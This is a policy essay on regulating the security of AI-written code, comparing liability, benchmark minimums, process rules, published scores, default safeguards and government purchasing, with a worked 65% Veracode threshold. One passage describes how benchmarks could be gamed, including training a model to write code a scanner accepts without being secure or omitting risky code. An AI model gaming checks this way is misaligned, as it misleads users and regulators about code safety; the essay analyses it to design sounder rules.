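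This approach sorts flaws into three groups. Vendors should find and fix the easy ones, and nobody can reasonably expect them to find the very hard ones. Courts would decide the cases in between, as they do for cars and buildings. Among flaws that AI tools write, the missing line in the logging function looks easy to find, while the one in curl, which four of eight leading models misdiagnosed, looks hard. A search function that accepts slow regular expressions probably belongs in between.

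Agreeing on the easy group is hard. Robert Thau, a commenter on Schneier's post, objects that people can understand a type of flaw without being able to detect every instance of it. He points to an argument by Robert Graham about path traversal, the type of flaw in the photo organiser's unpacking function. Thau's objection is somewhat weaker for a code generator. It can write the safe version every time, for example by checking the destination of every unpacked file, so it doesn't always have to detect the unsafe one.

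Code generators raise a further problem that Dempsey's approach wasn't designed for. A photo organiser either contains the flaw or doesn't, but a code generator may write the check that prevents it in 98 of 100 answers. A ban on listed flaws would then require the generator never to make a listed mistake, which no current model could manage. A rule would instead have to limit how often mistakes occur, and the right limit depends on how much code the tool writes. A tool that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 functions where it is possible, and writes ten million such functions a year, produces 10,000 flaws a year.

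Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, thinks lawmakers have focused on the wrong limit on liability. Most American proposals would make developers liable for vulnerabilities but not for other errors. Musser compares two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers put the NotPetya malware into accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group, which could hardly have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world with an update it had apparently rushed out without proper tests. The usual proposals could make Linkos Group liable but not CrowdStrike, because no attacker was involved in the second disaster.

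Musser also warns that such a rule would reward a company for rushing out a faulty update that harms its customers in order to remove a minor vulnerability. Code generators are especially prone to this problem, because a tool maker liable only for security flaws would have an incentive to ship code that is secure but often broken.

Musser would instead limit who can sue. Developers would owe a duty only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one, and courts would judge them by a standard like the one for professional malpractice. The photo company, but not its customers, could then sue the tool maker if it had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing for a well-known flaw. This would prevent one mistake in a popular product from leading to claims from everyone it affected. It would also exclude people who publish open-source software for anyone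 to use, since they have no such relationship with their users, though Musser notes that their liability is still in dispute.

Musser says that a law on software liability would apply to AI developers but doesn't examine their situation in detail. For code generators, the proposal would achieve little if toolmakers could exclude the duty in their terms of service. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a free account creates a close enough relationship for the duty to apply, because many vibe coders have only that.

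### Six ways to write the rule

Lawmakers could use any of the following designs, or several together:

| Rule | What a regulator could check | Who could evade it | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | The tool's results on secret tasks | Makers that train for the test; people who run open-weight models themselves | Whether a higher score leads to fewer attacks on real software |
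| Required processes | Test records and decisions about releases | Makers that produce good paperwork and change little | Which processes make generated code safer |
| Published security scores | Whether a repeat of the test gives the same score | Makers that test their best version and sell another | Whether buyers, especially novices, would use the scores |
| Safeguards on by default | What a new account does with ordinary requests | Makers that switch on a weak scanner | How many false alarms and broken programs result in everyday use |
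| Liability with a safe harbour | In court, whether the flaw was on the list and the maker followed the process | Makers without money, or outside the court's reach | How often anyone can prove which tool wrote a flaw |
| Government purchasing terms | The product, before the government pays for it | Makers that don't sell to governments, or sell them a special version | Whether improvements reach the public version |

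### A 65% minimum, worked through

Suppose a regulator requires every model to pass at least 65% of Veracode's 80 tasks, or 52 tasks. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives a pass rate of 62% for the two models behind GPT-5.5 in the July 2026 round. The table adds some models from 2025 for comparison, and its task counts are approximate.

| Model | Score | Tasks passed | Result |
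|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 72% | 58 | Pass |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 70% | 56 | Pass |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 54 | Pass |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 62% | 50 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 50 | Fail |
| GPT-5-chat (2025) | 52% | 42 | Fail |
| Qwen3.7-max | 50% | 40 | Fail |

Of the 11 models in the July round, only GPT-5.5 passes. The regulator would have taken Claude Opus 4.8 off the market and left GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model from the year before, on sale. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had passed easily, so the rule would have delayed some products by a few months or pushed their makers to improve them sooner.

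GPT-5.5 passes by only about two tasks, and the next two models fail by about two. If the regulator drew a new set of 80 similar, independent tasks for each test, a model that writes safe code 62% of the time would still pass about one test in three, and one that does so 68% of the time would fail about one in four. A fair rule would need several hundred tasks, or a margin of error around the pass mark.

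The regulator would also have to specify which version of a model a certificate covers. A certificate for "GPT-5" could cover both the reasoning model, which passes easily, and GPT-5-chat, which fails badly. Veracode tests models without the instructions and checks that a finished product adds. People use the finished product, so it would make more sense to test that, with its default settings.

A different benchmark could give quite different results. On Kabanov's tasks, where no model got above 36%, GPT-5.5 would have failed along with the rest. In the C and C++ test by Damie and colleagues, slightly older models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored almost the same, just behind Z.ai's GLM-5. OpenAI's models were among the safest on CWEval, as they were in Veracode's tests. But these researchers tested different sets of models, so nobody can tell how closely the rankings match overall.

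If the rule let tool makers choose their benchmark, they would choose one that makes their models look good. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max fails in the table above, but LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench* lists a score of 68.3% for another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the secure coding test of that name. That score would look good on a certificate, even though we can't tell how the model ranks because no other model is listed.

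Even on Veracode's own test, whether a model passes depends on the mix of tasks. A model with July's average pass rates (83% for SQL injection, 87% for encryption, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection) would score 49% if the test weighted the four weaknesses equally. If SQL injection and encryption each made up 40% of the tasks and the other two 10% each, the same model would score 71% and pass without any change to its code.

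A tool maker can achieve the same result by training the model to clean every log message, and nothing else:

```
before: (83 + 87 + 15 +  12) / 4 = 49%
after:  (83 + 87 + 15 + 100) / 4 = 71%
```

This model moves from well below the line to well above it by learning one habit. People who keep logs would benefit, but the model still fails 85% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and is no better at the many weaknesses that Veracode doesn't test. The habit is also easy to teach, as Farinha's experiment with Claude Code showed.

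A tool maker could also pass the test by less honest methods. Veracode uses its own scanner to decide whether code is safe, so a tool maker could train a model to write code that the scanner accepts, even if the code isn't secure. Lunghi and colleagues found that getting rid of a scanner's alerts was much easier than making the code secure. A model could even pass by leaving out the risky part of the function, unless the regulator also checked that the code worked.

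A regulator can make all this harder. It could keep the tasks secret and replace them often, attack the running code instead of scanning it, count only code that works, and set a minimum score for each weakness as well as for the average. A minimum of 65% on each of Veracode's four weaknesses would probably have excluded every model in the summer round, because almost all models do badly on log injection. The regulator might therefore start with a low minimum for the hardest weaknesses and raise it each year. But if the tasks are secret, outside researchers can't check whether they are fair.

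### Processes, published scores and default safeguards

A rule about processes would not require choosing a number. It might require a tool maker to test each new version on its default settings, compare the results with the previous version's for every weakness, and fix or explain anything that got worse. Such a comparison would have shown Google that Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone back to writing programs that run visitors' text as code. The rule could also require a way to report a tool's recurring flaws to its maker.

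Dempsey's criticism applies here, because a company can follow every step and still sell a bad product. One reader of Schneier's post makes the same complaint about safe harbours. An inspector can reduce the problem by repeating some of the tests instead of only reading the records. It is also unclear which steps a rule should require. The EFF can point to well-established precautions for companies that test AI systems on the internet, but the NCSC's admission that nobody knows exactly what is needed applies to generated code.

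Requiring tool makers to publish security scores would demand less of them. They could sell any tool they liked but would have to disclose how often its code fails, for each weakness and language, with the settings customers get. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, favours "transparent, evidence-based safety" over restrictions on access to models. Companies like Lovable, which build products on other companies' models, could use the scores to choose safer models for users who would never look up the scores themselves. Veracode has published scores for more than a year, and the top models have improved in that time, but other pressures could explain the improvement. A study comparing developers' progress on weaknesses with and without published scores would be a better test of whether publishing them helps.

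Default safeguards suit novices, who need the most help, because many of the stronger checks are now extras that they seldom install. A rule could require a security check on every change that involves logins, file access or database queries, and let users switch it off if they give a reason.

An inspector could test compliance by opening a new account, leaving the default settings in place and making a few hundred ordinary requests, each known to invite a particular security flaw. This would work for any product, even if its maker reveals nothing about its training, and the maker would find it hard to tell the inspector from a customer. The rule would have to specify which flaws the safeguard must catch. If it only required "a scanner", a tool maker could comply by installing one like Bandit, which has no check for log injection. The rule would also need to limit how often the safeguard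 raises false alarms or breaks programs, or users would switch it off.

### Liability and purchasing

The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy revived the debate on software liability, according to the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. They also discuss how to assign responsibility along the chain of companies that build and use an AI system, which is the main difficulty with generated code too.

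Under Dempsey's approach, the photo company would first have to show that the missing check on unpacked files was on the list of basic flaws. If it wasn't, the tool maker could rely on the safe harbour by showing that it had tested for such flaws and switched on reasonable safeguards. The photo company would also have to prove that the tool wrote the function, which is hard if someone has deleted the AI tag. A rule could require coding agents to keep a record of each change for the customer, which would help both sides and also show whether the developer had asked for the unsafe version or ignored a warning.

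Liability's main advantage over the other designs is that the threat of damages gives tool makers a reason to fix flaws that no regulator has listed. But the damages could be enormous. Schneier calculates that if 10% of Google's AI summaries contain mistakes, the company publishes 16,000 faulty ones every second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower, but the same reasoning applies to a tool that writes millions of functions a day. Without a cap on damages or something like Musser's limit on who can sue, a tool maker might stop serving hobbyists, who bring in little money and are the least likely to check the code.

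Governments could also set requirements as customers, which would take less new law. A ministry that buys a coding agent for its programmers can demand a minimum score on secret tasks, safeguards that run by default, and to be told when a new version gets worse at something. If the tool fails, the ministry can buy another, and nobody else loses access. BSA, a software industry group, supports the general idea, at least for India. It wants public buyers there to put security and access to the best technology ahead of requirements to buy local products, a policy that would also suit foreign suppliers.

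Purchasing terms reach vibe coders only if the tool maker improves the version everyone uses. The maker might do that to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions, or it might reserve the better safeguards for government contracts. But a large public buyer could produce much of the evidence that the other designs lack. It could give some departments the tool with extra safeguards and others the standard version, then have outside testers attack the software each group builds. If a higher benchmark score led to fewer successful attacks, lawmakers would have a much better basis for requiring one.
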